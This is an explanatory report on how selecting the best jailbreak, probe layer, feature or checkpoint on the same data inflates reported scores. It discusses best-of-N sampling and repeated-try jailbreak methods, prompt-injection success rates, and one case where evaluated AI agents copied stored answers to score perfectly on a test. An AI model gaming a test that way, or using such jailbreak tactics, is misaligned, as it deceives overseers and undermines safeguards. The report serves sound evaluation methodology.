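# The winner's curse in alignment research when jailbreaks, probes and checkpoints are chosen and scored on the same data

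## The winner's curse and where it enters alignment research

The winner's curse occurs when people measure several options with some noise, pick the one that scores highest and report that same score as the result. The reported score tends to be higher than the option's true performance. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to test whether they do, often works this way.

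Suppose a researcher writes ten attack prompts, each designed to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests it should refuse, and tests them all on the same 100 requests. Unknown to the researcher, each prompt would succeed on 30% of requests in the long run. On this batch, though, one prompt gets 27 successes and another gets 33. If the prompts' chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will typically get about 37, roughly one and a half standard errors above the true rate. The researcher keeps that prompt and reports a 37% success rate, but anyone who runs it on 100 new requests should expect 30 successes.

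The researcher did not cheat, and each of the ten scores is unbiased, meaning right on average. If the researcher had chosen prompt four before seeing any results and tested it on many batches, its scores would have averaged 30%. But that guarantee applies to a prompt chosen in advance. The highest-scoring prompt can differ from batch to batch, depending on luck, and picking it each time leaves out the unlucky low scores that would balance the lucky high ones.

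The ten prompts need not be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Compare the candidate that scored highest with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, and the winner's true value is no higher than that of the truly best. So:

(winner's score − winner's true value) ≥ (truly best candidate's score − its true value)

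The right-hand side averages zero because the truly best candidate is the same on every batch and its score is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero when one candidate is so far ahead that it wins on every batch, because selecting the winner is then the same as choosing that candidate in advance.

In this report, a *candidate* is one of the options being compared, here the ten prompts, and an *item* is one test case, here a harmful request. The *selection set* is the set of items whose scores decide which candidate the researcher keeps, here all 100 requests. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a measured score, here about 4.6 percentage points. *Selection inflation* is the winner's score on the selection set minus its expected score on fresh items from the same source, here seven points. The *target quantity*, which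 statisticians call the "estimand", is the true value that the reported number should estimate.

Much of the trouble comes from not stating which quantity a score is meant to estimate. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that a reported score might be used to answer. The first is which candidate looked best on the items used in the search, and 37% is a correct part of that answer. The second is how well the same search, run again, would do on average on fresh data. The two coincide when there has been no search. After a search, 37% is the wrong number for a reader who wants to know how the system will behave, because that reader needs an answer about fresh data.

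### What alignment researchers choose among

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, often by rewording the request or placing it in a story. Researchers rate jailbreaks by *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a *judge*, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attack on Google's model counts as a success only if it evades a monitor and an automated rater then finds the response harmful.

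An ASR is noisy not only because of the choice of requests but also because models usually answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured this by collecting ten answers to each prompt. For most prompts, the judge gave all ten answers the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores spanned the whole scale. An attack can therefore win a comparison because it happened to get favorable answers, even when the requests are held fixed.

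A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Language models often have dozens of layers, and a researcher can train a probe on each layer and keep the best one. The candidates are the layers, along with any settings the researcher varied. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.

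Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give researchers far more candidates to choose from. An SAE is an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called *features*, and researchers hope that each has one meaning. Someone looking for a "deception feature" may rank thousands of features by how well they separate deceptive text from honest text, then study the top one.

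A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. A training run can produce dozens of them, and a team that scores them all on a safety test and keeps the best is repeating the ten-prompt experiment with checkpoints instead of prompts.

The error can overstate or understate risk, depending on what was selected. An overrated jailbreak makes a model look more dangerous than it is. An overrated deception probe makes monitoring look more reliable than it is, and an overrated checkpoint makes the model look safer than it is.

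Machine learning researchers have long guarded against part of this by keeping data for different purposes apart. They use training data to set the parameters of a model or probe, and selection data (called "validation data" in many papers) to decide which of the trained candidates to keep. A *held-out set* consists of items that played no part in choosing or tuning any candidate. Most researchers know not to report a score on training data, but selection data are easier to mistake for clean data because no candidate has learned from them. In the ten-prompt case, selection alone made the reported score seven points too high, with no training involved. A held-out set also becomes a selection set once somebody uses it to pick a winner. The standard remedies are *sample splitting*, which means choosing the candidate on one part of the data and scoring it on another, and *shrinkage*, which means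 pulling an extreme estimate towards the average of its group by an amount set by the noise.

### From oil leases to language models

According to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield. They wanted to explain why oil companies were earning so little on the offshore leases they had won. Each company bids according to its estimate of a tract's value, so the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. Even if the companies' estimates are right on average across all the tracts they bid on, their estimates for the tracts they win will be too high. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical treatment, supported the hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally.

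The economist Thaler (1988) recommends demonstrating the winner's curse in class by auctioning off a jar of coins. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the jar's value, because people bid cautiously, but the winning bid will be above it. So a group can be too pessimistic on average and still produce a winner who is too optimistic.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the curse can arise without the rival bidders of an auction, so it can also affect a researcher comparing probe layers. A single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The ten attack prompts are a version of one of their worked examples. The idea seems to be easy to discover and easy to forget. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics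 blog, describes an article the blogger had co-written, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's and overlapped heavily with it. The article was cited three times in twenty years.

The problem received more public attention in brain imaging. A functional MRI study records activity at about 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers commonly pick out the voxels that respond to their experiment and analyse those further. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised using the same data for both steps, which they called "double dipping". They reviewed the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, and they could not tell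 how large the distortions were.

Their demonstration on real data is more telling than the count. Volunteers had looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgment tasks. The researchers selected responsive voxels using all the scans, then split the scans into training and test halves and tried to decode the kind of object and the task from those voxels. Accuracy exceeded 90% for both, where chance was 50%. Then they ran random numbers through the same procedure and got equivalent results. When they redid the voxel selection independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, while object decoding fell to about 75% and remained significant. The task result was an artefact and the object result was real but exaggerated, and the original scores gave no way to tell them apart. The analysis had a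 test set, but the voxel selection had already used it. A probe has the same defect if someone chose its layer using all the data.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) made the case within machine learning in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated a thousand small data sets from a known source and, on each, adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its estimated error. They estimated the error by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The estimate kept falling for as long as they tuned, but the true error, which they could compute because they knew the source, fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. Heavy selection can therefore make the score too optimistic and also lead to a worse choice of classifier.

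Cawley and Talbot also examined how this affects published comparisons. On thirteen standard data sets, three classifiers performed almost identically when the settings were chosen afresh for each division of the data. They then evaluated one of the three with a popular shortcut, which chooses settings on the first five divisions and reuses them for all the rest. On a data set named "heart", this lowered the classifier's error from 16.7% to 15.7%, although the three classifiers had differed there by under 0.2 points when settings were chosen afresh. Across all thirteen data sets, the shortcut made the classifier appear statistically superior to the other two, a result they describe as entirely spurious. The winner's curse accounted for only part of the shortcut's advantage. The shortcut also takes the median of five sets of settings, which makes them more stable, and some optimism remained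 even when no test data had leaked into the choice.

Researchers in other fields have since found versions of the winner's curse. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, simulated 500 identical cells, used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters and then tested five genes for differences between the clusters. All five looked significant. For language models, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the effect on public leaderboards. They estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 ranked entries, was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of that leaderboard's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

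### Other reasons a score comes out too high

Not every inflated score is a case of the winner's curse, and the other causes need different cures.

Leakage happens when test items or their answers reach the system under test. This usually happens through training data, since a model trained on the questions can recite the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a cruder form, in which AI agents under evaluation found stored results from earlier runs on their machine and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis cases. Without the files or any tools to look for them, the same setup scored 68.1%. Such leakage can inflate the score of a single candidate. The winner's curse requires several candidates, but it can occur even when none of them has had access to the answers. Keeping a benchmark private therefore does not remove it, as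 Xu and colleagues point out.

Leaving failures out of the report is a separate fault. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish the selective reporting of accurate results from the distortion of the results themselves. If the researcher with the ten prompts publishes all ten scores, the reporting is complete, but 37% still overestimates the winning prompt's true success rate by seven points. The spread of scores, from 23% to 37%, at least gives readers grounds to suspect luck. Conversely, a researcher could measure many attacks very precisely and publish only the ones that worked. Each number would be accurate, but readers would get a false impression of how often attacks succeed. This need not involve bad faith. *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, a paper on brain-imaging methods, notes that researchers may adjust an analysis until it agrees with earlier studies, or drop the alternatives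 for lack of space. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) addresses the two faults separately. It recommends that researchers record every attempt, including failed calls and retries, and that they distinguish the evaluation that guided an attack from the one that reports its result.

A test can also differ from its intended use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes two such gaps in jailbreak research. The harmful prompts in a test may not represent the harmful requests that matter, and the judge's verdict may not match the true criterion for success. As an example, the paper cites a published claim that jailbreaks succeed most often, over 80% of the time, on requests about political activities. It calls this claim misleading because the measurement behind it was invalid. Fresh items from the same source would have the same problem, so they would not expose it.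 Adding more items reduces selection inflation but would not fix this problem.

In practice, the causes of a drop in score can be hard to separate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers tuned an AI judge's instructions on 15 directories of files until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same instructions, agreement was only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. Some of that 28-point drop is presumably selection inflation, because the developers were tuning for a good score on a very small sample. But the 15 directories may also have been easier or less varied than the rest, and we can't tell from these figures alone how much each factor contributed.

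## What sets the size of the inflation

In the ten-prompt example, the seven points of inflation are the product of two numbers: the standard error of a single score, and a multiplier that depends only on how many prompts compete. To see where the multiplier comes from, write each prompt's score as

score = p + e × Z

where p is the true success rate that all ten prompts share, e is the standard error and Z is the prompt's luck, counted in standard errors. With 100 requests, Z closely follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since p and e are the same for every prompt, the highest score goes to the luckiest prompt. Its average inflation is therefore

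inflation = e × κ

where κ (kappa) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one draw for each candidate.

For two candidates, κ can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal draws, the midpoint averages zero and the distance averages 1.13, so κ is 0.56. For ten candidates, κ is 1.54. Calculating it takes a computer or a printed table, but a rough check is easy. Each prompt has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true rate, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half. The best of ten is therefore more than 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time, which fits an average excess of 1.54. On 100 requests, a prompt with a true rate of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage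 points, and multiplying that by 1.54 gives the seven points.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A researcher who tries 1,000 equally good prompts instead of ten raises the inflation from 7 points to 15. Even picking the better of two prompts adds 2.6 points.

Textbooks often approximate κ by √(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that this works only for large K; for four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03. The formula is safer as an upper bound. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves a bound of this form, so with normal errors the average inflation cannot exceed e × √(2 ln K).

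The normal curve is an approximation, because a success rate must lie between 0% and 100%. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compares a normal model's predictions with the overstatement measured in 444 combinations of candidates, test size and test design. The measured overstatement was typically about 0.9 times the model's prediction. The model did worst on tiny tests of nearly perfect candidates. With eight items per candidate and every candidate above 95% accuracy, it predicted an overstatement of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the measured figure was 2.1 to 2.4. The paper also proves an upper bound on the overstatement for errors of any shape, which is 9.7 points for ten prompts with independent errors.

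When true success rates are near zero, the approximation can instead underestimate the inflation. Suppose ten jailbreaks each truly succeed on 2% of requests. On a batch of 100 requests, the best of them will score 4.4% on average, so the inflation is 2.4 points, while the formula gives 2.2. The inflation is small in absolute terms, but it makes the reported attack look more than twice as effective as it is. This matters for well-defended models, where low success rates are normal.

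### More items

When candidates are equally good, the inflation is proportional to the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Running the ten prompts on 400 requests instead of 100 halves the inflation to 3.5 points.

De la Pena and colleagues derive the same rule by tracking scores item by item. Applied to the ten prompts, their result implies that the leading prompt's surplus of lucky successes grows more and more slowly as requests are added, so it shrinks as a share of the requests. The surplus is about 3.5 successes after 25 requests (14%), 7 after 100 (7%) and 14 after 400 (3.5%).

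Expected inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues calculated that holding it to half a point at the top of the 500-task SWE-bench Verified leaderboard would require about 2,500 tasks, and a quarter of a point about 10,000, assuming that the models and the kind of task stayed the same. Their audit of 14 leaderboards fits this pattern at the extremes. The two largest corrections to a leader's score, 3.9 and 3.1 points, were on benchmarks with 50 tasks each, and the smallest, about 0.1 points, was on the largest benchmark, which had 988.

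### Errors that all candidates share

The seven-point figure assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. But the ten prompts ran on the same 100 requests, and if that batch happened to contain many easy ones, all ten scores would be too high. This shared error would not affect which prompt scored highest, and it would average out over many batches. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates produces a winner's curse.

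If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ (rho), the part that differs has a standard error of e × √(1 − ρ), so the formula becomes

inflation = e × √(1 − ρ) × κ

The seven points fall to five if the correlation is 0.5 and to 2.2 if it is 0.9, which is conceivable for light rewordings of a single jailbreak. A thousand near-copies therefore produce much less inflation than a thousand different attacks. Randomness in the model's answers works against this reduction, because each prompt gets its own random answers even when the requests are the same. Hu and Tang note that this kind of noise should make the curse larger.

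Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that 0.5 is a realistic figure, at least for rewrites of one text. They studied language models that try to improve their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its current instruction, scores them on a small set of questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang measured each new version's gain over the current one and split the chance error in that gain into a part common to all four versions and a part specific to each. The specific part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance. Putting the whole error into the formula for equally good candidates would overstate the inflation by roughly 30% to 50%.

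Sharing items also has a more practical advantage. Viakhirev and colleagues tested one language model in eight configurations, which varied the randomness of its answers, whether it saw worked examples and whether it reasoned step by step. They then simulated choosing among the eight with a budget of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. One design gave all eight configurations the same 64 questions, and the other gave each configuration a separate set of eight.

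*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains that researchers measure the curse in more than one way. Selection inflation is the winner's score minus its own true value, but some researchers instead subtract the true value of the best candidate, which may not have won. Viakhirev and colleagues report the gap to the best configuration, which was 3.1 points with shared questions and 18.9 with separate ones. Adding the accuracy lost by sometimes picking a worse configuration gives selection inflation of 3.5 and 21.4 points.

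That is a sixfold difference for the same number of questions. Having one-eighth as many questions per configuration accounts for a factor of about 2.8. The rest arises because shared errors cancel and because real differences between the configurations are easier to see with less noise. In all 220 pairs of designs that could be compared reliably, the shared design overstated the result less. A researcher with a fixed number of test runs should therefore test every candidate on the same items.

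### Real differences between candidates

The winner's score is inflated most when the candidates are equally good, because the winner is then always the one with the largest error in its favor. When some candidates are truly better than others, a better candidate can beat a luckier one and win with a smaller error.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models on 500 tasks. When the models' true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. When the rates are 50% and 60%, the inflation falls to 0.008 points. When Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulation figures in their original article on the optimizer's curse, they also reported that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Real leaderboards behave similarly. One pooled benchmark in Xu and colleagues' audit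 had only 318 tasks, but its leader ranked first in 99% of their resamples, and the correction was only 0.12 points.

For more than two candidates, Hu and Tang give a formula that covers everything between a dead heat and a runaway leader:

inflation = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

It needs two new quantities, both calculated from s and e, where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true performance and e here means the standard error of only the unshared part of the noise.

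- σ (sigma) is √(s² + e²), the spread of the measured scores once any shared error has cancelled.
- h² is s² / σ², the fraction of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences.

Measured scores have a spread of σ, so the winner leads the average candidate by σ × κ. If true performance and errors both follow normal distributions, then on average a fraction h² of any measured lead, including the winner's, is real, and the remaining 1 − h² is luck. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. When the candidates are equally good, s and h² are both zero and the formula reduces to e × κ.

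Suppose the ten prompts do differ, and the spread of their true success rates equals the noise, 4.6 points each. Then σ is 6.5 points, and the winner leads the average prompt by 6.5 × 1.54, or about 10 points. Since h² is one half, the winner is really about 5 points better than average, and the other 5 points are inflation. The search was worth doing, even though the reported score is too high. If the true spread were three times the noise, the winner would lead by about 22 points, of which only about 2 would be inflation.

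The formula also shows that adding test items reduces the noise, which raises the share of the lead that is real. If spread and noise are equal at 100 requests, going to 400 cuts the inflation from 5 points to 1.6. If the prompts were all equally good, the same increase would only halve the inflation. The benefit is smallest when candidates are nearly tied, as they often are late in a search, when a researcher is comparing small refinements of something that already works.

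### Keeping a candidate only if it beats a baseline

Many searches also keep the winner only if it scores above the current best candidate or some other baseline. This rule can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate.

Suppose a researcher knows an old prompt's success rate from thousands of requests and tests one new prompt that is actually worse by one standard error, or 4.6 points. If the researcher reported the new prompt's score whatever the result, the score would be unbiased. But the researcher adopts the new prompt only if it scores higher than the old one, which requires an error of more than 4.6 points in its favor and happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, by Hu and Tang's calculation, the average error is 1.53 standard errors, or 7 points, so the new prompt appears about 2.4 points better than the old one even though it is 4.6 points worse. The score of a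 single bad prompt adopted this way is inflated about as much as the best score among ten equally good prompts.

The extra bias is largest when most candidates are worse than the baseline, because those that pass then do so mainly by luck. Hu and Tang faced this situation after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, when only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. The rule also makes shared errors a source of bias again. If the baseline does badly on a batch of items by chance, every candidate looks better in comparison. Without the rule, this would average out across batches, but with it, more candidates are adopted on batches where the baseline did badly.

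For first-round adoptions on sets of 16 questions, Hu and Tang's model implies an overstatement of 6.0 points if it leaves out the rule and 9.0 points if it includes it. The 21 such adoptions in their pre-registered runs overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average. The close match with 9.0 is partly luck, because the model was several points too high in some settings and several points too low in others.

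The same effect could cost money. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) simulates an open contest that pays people for improving on the current best entry. When the organisers measured each improvement on the same runs they had used to decide whether to accept it, they credited contestants with 6,974 units of progress, but the true figure was 3,194. A contestant who submitted 100 useless candidates collected $16,707.

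### How well the formula fits

Hu and Tang checked their formula for the best candidate, before any comparison with a baseline, on data that showed how much of a winner's lead was real. They used nine settings, which combined three Qwen language models with tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages by topic and solving school maths problems. In each setting, they had scored every candidate instruction on 600 held-out questions. They randomly chose between 8 and 256 of those questions as a selection set and used the rest to measure true performance. They then picked each round's best candidate on the selection set and compared its lead over the round's average on the two sets of questions. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

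Hu and Tang tried to predict the ratio of the true lead to the measured lead, which the formula puts at h². Assuming normal distributions, the prediction missed by 0.064 on average, so if 40% of a lead was real, the formula would typically give between 34% and 46%. When they replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the one they had observed, the average miss fell to 0.034. The normal version tended to overestimate how much of the winner's lead was real in settings with a few extreme candidates, because an occasional disastrous rewrite widens the spread of true performance, and so raises h², without separating the candidates competing for first place.

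This is good evidence that the formula describes selection correctly, but weaker evidence that a researcher could predict the inflation in advance, because Hu and Tang took the formula's inputs from the same runs. Someone who wants to shrink a winner's score has to estimate h² without a large held-out set, which is harder.

With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The range is wide because the true spread of the candidates varied from 0.6 points in one setting to about 8 in another. Where the candidates barely differ, a researcher can learn almost nothing from 16 questions about which is best.

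### Inflation by number of candidates and items

The figures below are e × κ in percentage points, assuming every candidate has a true success rate of 30% and errors are independent. Shared errors or real differences between candidates would lower the figures, and requiring the winner to beat a strong baseline could raise them. The 25-item column is rough because the normal approximation is poor for so few items.

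| Candidates | 25 items | 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 29.7 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

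## Choosing the strongest jailbreak

The researcher with ten prompts makes one choice after seeing all the scores, but most jailbreak studies involve several choices. The attack software may choose among answers or prompts as it runs, and the researchers may then choose among settings or whole methods. Each kind of choice requires a different kind of fresh data.

At the lowest level, the choice is among a model's answers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studies an attack that sends many variants of a request and stops at the first harmful answer. The researchers later sent the successful variants another 100 times each. On average, these worked again only 30% of the time with text, 25% with images and 15% with audio. During the search, each had succeeded on its only try, a success rate of 100%. The researchers could correct that estimate by sampling new answers to the same prompts, without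 any new requests.

Some attacks search for a separate prompt for each request. A prompt found for one request is no use for another, so a researcher has to run the whole search again on new requests to score the attack. Other attacks search for a single prompt that works on any request, and the researcher scores these by testing that same prompt on new requests, as in the ten-prompt example.

Many attacks also have settings, such as the number of rounds they run for. A researcher who tries 36 combinations and keeps the best one needs new requests to score it, as does one who compares eight methods and names a winner. *Claudini* (2026) tuned existing attack methods with a conventional optimiser, and results kept improving on the tuning targets but stalled on held-out targets. Methods found by an AI agent improved on both, so a long search does not always end in a false gain.

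At all four levels, researchers should repeat only the choices that are part of the attack when they test it on new requests. An attack that tries 50 prompts on each request and keeps whichever works may do so again, because a real attacker would. But a researcher who compared six versions of that attack must settle on one before seeing the new results.

### At least one success in K tries

Many studies count a request as broken if any of K tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

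1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392.

These figures measure how often at least one of K tries succeeds, rather than how often a single try does. They are not inflated, because anyone who makes K tries on each of a fresh set of requests should get the same rate on average. It is a mistake to read a K-try rate as a single-try rate, or to compare one attack's K-try rate with another's single-try rate.

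The winning prompt's 37% is different, because the prompt won't average 37% on new requests. For a K-try rate, the researcher takes the best result within each request and then averages over requests. In the ten-prompt search, the researcher first averages each prompt's results over the requests and then takes the best average. Only the second procedure uses the reported score to decide which prompt to report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that researchers have used "Top-1" for both, which makes them harder to tell apart.

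A researcher can estimate a K-try rate without running K tries over and over. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an unbiased estimator from earlier work on code generation. If n recorded tries on a request include c successes, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to pick K tries out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of K tries that contain at least one success. With three successes in 100 tries, for example, the estimated ten-try rate is 27%.

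The formula with p applies to a single request. Putting the average success rate of many requests into it overestimates the success rate over repeated tries, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose an attack has an average single-try rate of 20%. If it has a 20% chance on every request, its 49-try rate is practically 100%. If it always works on 20 requests out of 100 and never on the other 80, its 49-try rate is still 20%.

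Real models fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% for 100. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also shows a large gap. Making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula gives almost 100%.

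*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences between requests by assuming that their success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests are nearly immune. If α is 0.4, about 40% of the requests unbroken after N tries remain unbroken after ten times as many. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

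Which jailbreak is strongest may depend on how many tries each one gets. Feng and colleagues found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was weaker with a single try was stronger by the fifteenth.

The tries also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that one part of its experiment had recorded the same attempt many times. Neither the prompt nor the model's behavior had varied, so N tries were worth no more than one. The fault was hard to spot by reading the stored answers because each one was genuine. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of tries. In its corrected runs, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

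### 392 answers against one

*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published comparison that mixed the two quantities. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. They took one answer per request for GCG. For their own attack, they collected 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings that control the randomness of the model's output. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer for the judge.

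So the 89% is close to a success rate over 392 tries, while the 31% is the rate for a single try. If each try had a 1% chance of success, a request would almost always count as a failure for GCG and a success for the new attack. Huang and colleagues could have made a closer comparison by trying 392 of the 500 successive prompts that GCG had gone through for each request.

The critique then tested whether the choice among 49 settings had mattered. It sampled 49 answers to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each setting. On the 13B model, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, while the 49-try rate climbed as randomness increased.

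Their explanation is that more randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others. These gains and losses cancel in the single-try average, but over 49 tries the gains outweigh the losses, because a request with a 2% chance per try succeeds 63% of the time. The settings therefore mainly helped attackers who could try many times. The result was less clear on the smaller 7B model, where the single-try rate also rose with randomness.

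The critique also examines how much elaborate attacks add to simple repetition. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 tries per request, with plain requests sent only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 0.88, most of the others scored below 0.6, and the plain requests scored 0.31. In the critique, sending the same plain requests 50 times each, at high randomness, raised their score to 0.83. The critique used a different judge, so the remaining gap of 0.05 means little.

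A jailbreak can clearly beat plain repetition when both get the same number of tries. Some of those plain requests were barely harmful, which makes repetition look more effective, and Llama 2 is an old model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* compared its attack with repetition at 500 tries each. The attack's success rate was 24% on Gemini Pro, 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude Sonnet, which was 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rate for repetition. A study that gives the two methods different numbers of tries cannot show whether the attack is better.

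*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that, on the model Vicuna, an attack with up to 25 answers per request beat an attack with one answer by 64% to 32%. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five answers, the second won by 66% to 16%. The number of tries may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one. They used only 50 requests and did not repeat the experiment, but chance alone is unlikely to change the gap between the attacks by 82 points.

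In the same study, no unmodified requests to Llama 2 succeeded when the researchers sent them once, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries, according to the same judge. The paper recommends giving unmodified requests as many tries as the attack and publishing a curve of success against the number of tries. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score.

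### The best of many settings

Most jailbreaks have settings, and researchers tend to report the success rate for the best combination, or for a handful. Later researchers then treat the reported rate as the strength of the attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object to this in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They want researchers to publish the success rate of every combination they tried, along with two summary figures.

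The first figure measures how untypical the best combination is:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

The first figure is 0 if all combinations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one combination works. The second figure, union coverage, is the share of requests that at least one combination broke.

Two attacks were tested on 100 requests. The first, PAIR, used three templates, each run for one, two or three rounds, which gave nine combinations. On Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 69% of requests and the average combination on 39.7%, for a variant sensitivity of 0.425. For 88% of requests, at least one of the three templates succeeded when run for three rounds. The second attack had 36 combinations. The best succeeded on 81% of requests and the average on 15.9%, for a variant sensitivity of 0.80. For every request, at least one of the 36 combinations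 succeeded.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best rate exaggerates how well the attack typically works and understates how many requests an attacker can get through by trying several combinations. A defender who blocks only the best combination may leave the others working.

Their case for publishing all the rates is strong, and doing so takes little extra work, because researchers who report a best combination must already have run the others. The summary figures need more care. The mean depends on which combinations the researcher chose to include, and adding a few ineffective ones raises the variant sensitivity without changing the threat. For PAIR, much of the variant sensitivity comes from the shorter runs. Counting only the three-round runs, the three templates averaged 59%, and the variant sensitivity falls from 0.425 to 0.145. Comparing union coverage with the best combination's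 rate again involves unequal numbers of tries, because in the second attack union coverage allows 36 tries per request and the best combination gets one. To show that the combinations succeed on different requests, the researchers would also have to run the best one 36 times on each request.

The winner's curse explains very little of the gap between 81% and 15.9%. Maple and colleagues chose and scored the best combination on the same 100 requests, so some inflation is likely, but only close rivals contribute to it. The runner-up scored 80% and the next combination 70%. For two equally good candidates with a true rate near 80%, the formula from the previous section gives an inflation of about two points, and less if their errors are correlated. The rest of the gap reflects real differences between settings. On the better-defended Llama-3.1-8B, two combinations tied for the best rate, only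 17%, and a third scored 13%. The inflation there could be two or three points, a much larger share of the reported rate.

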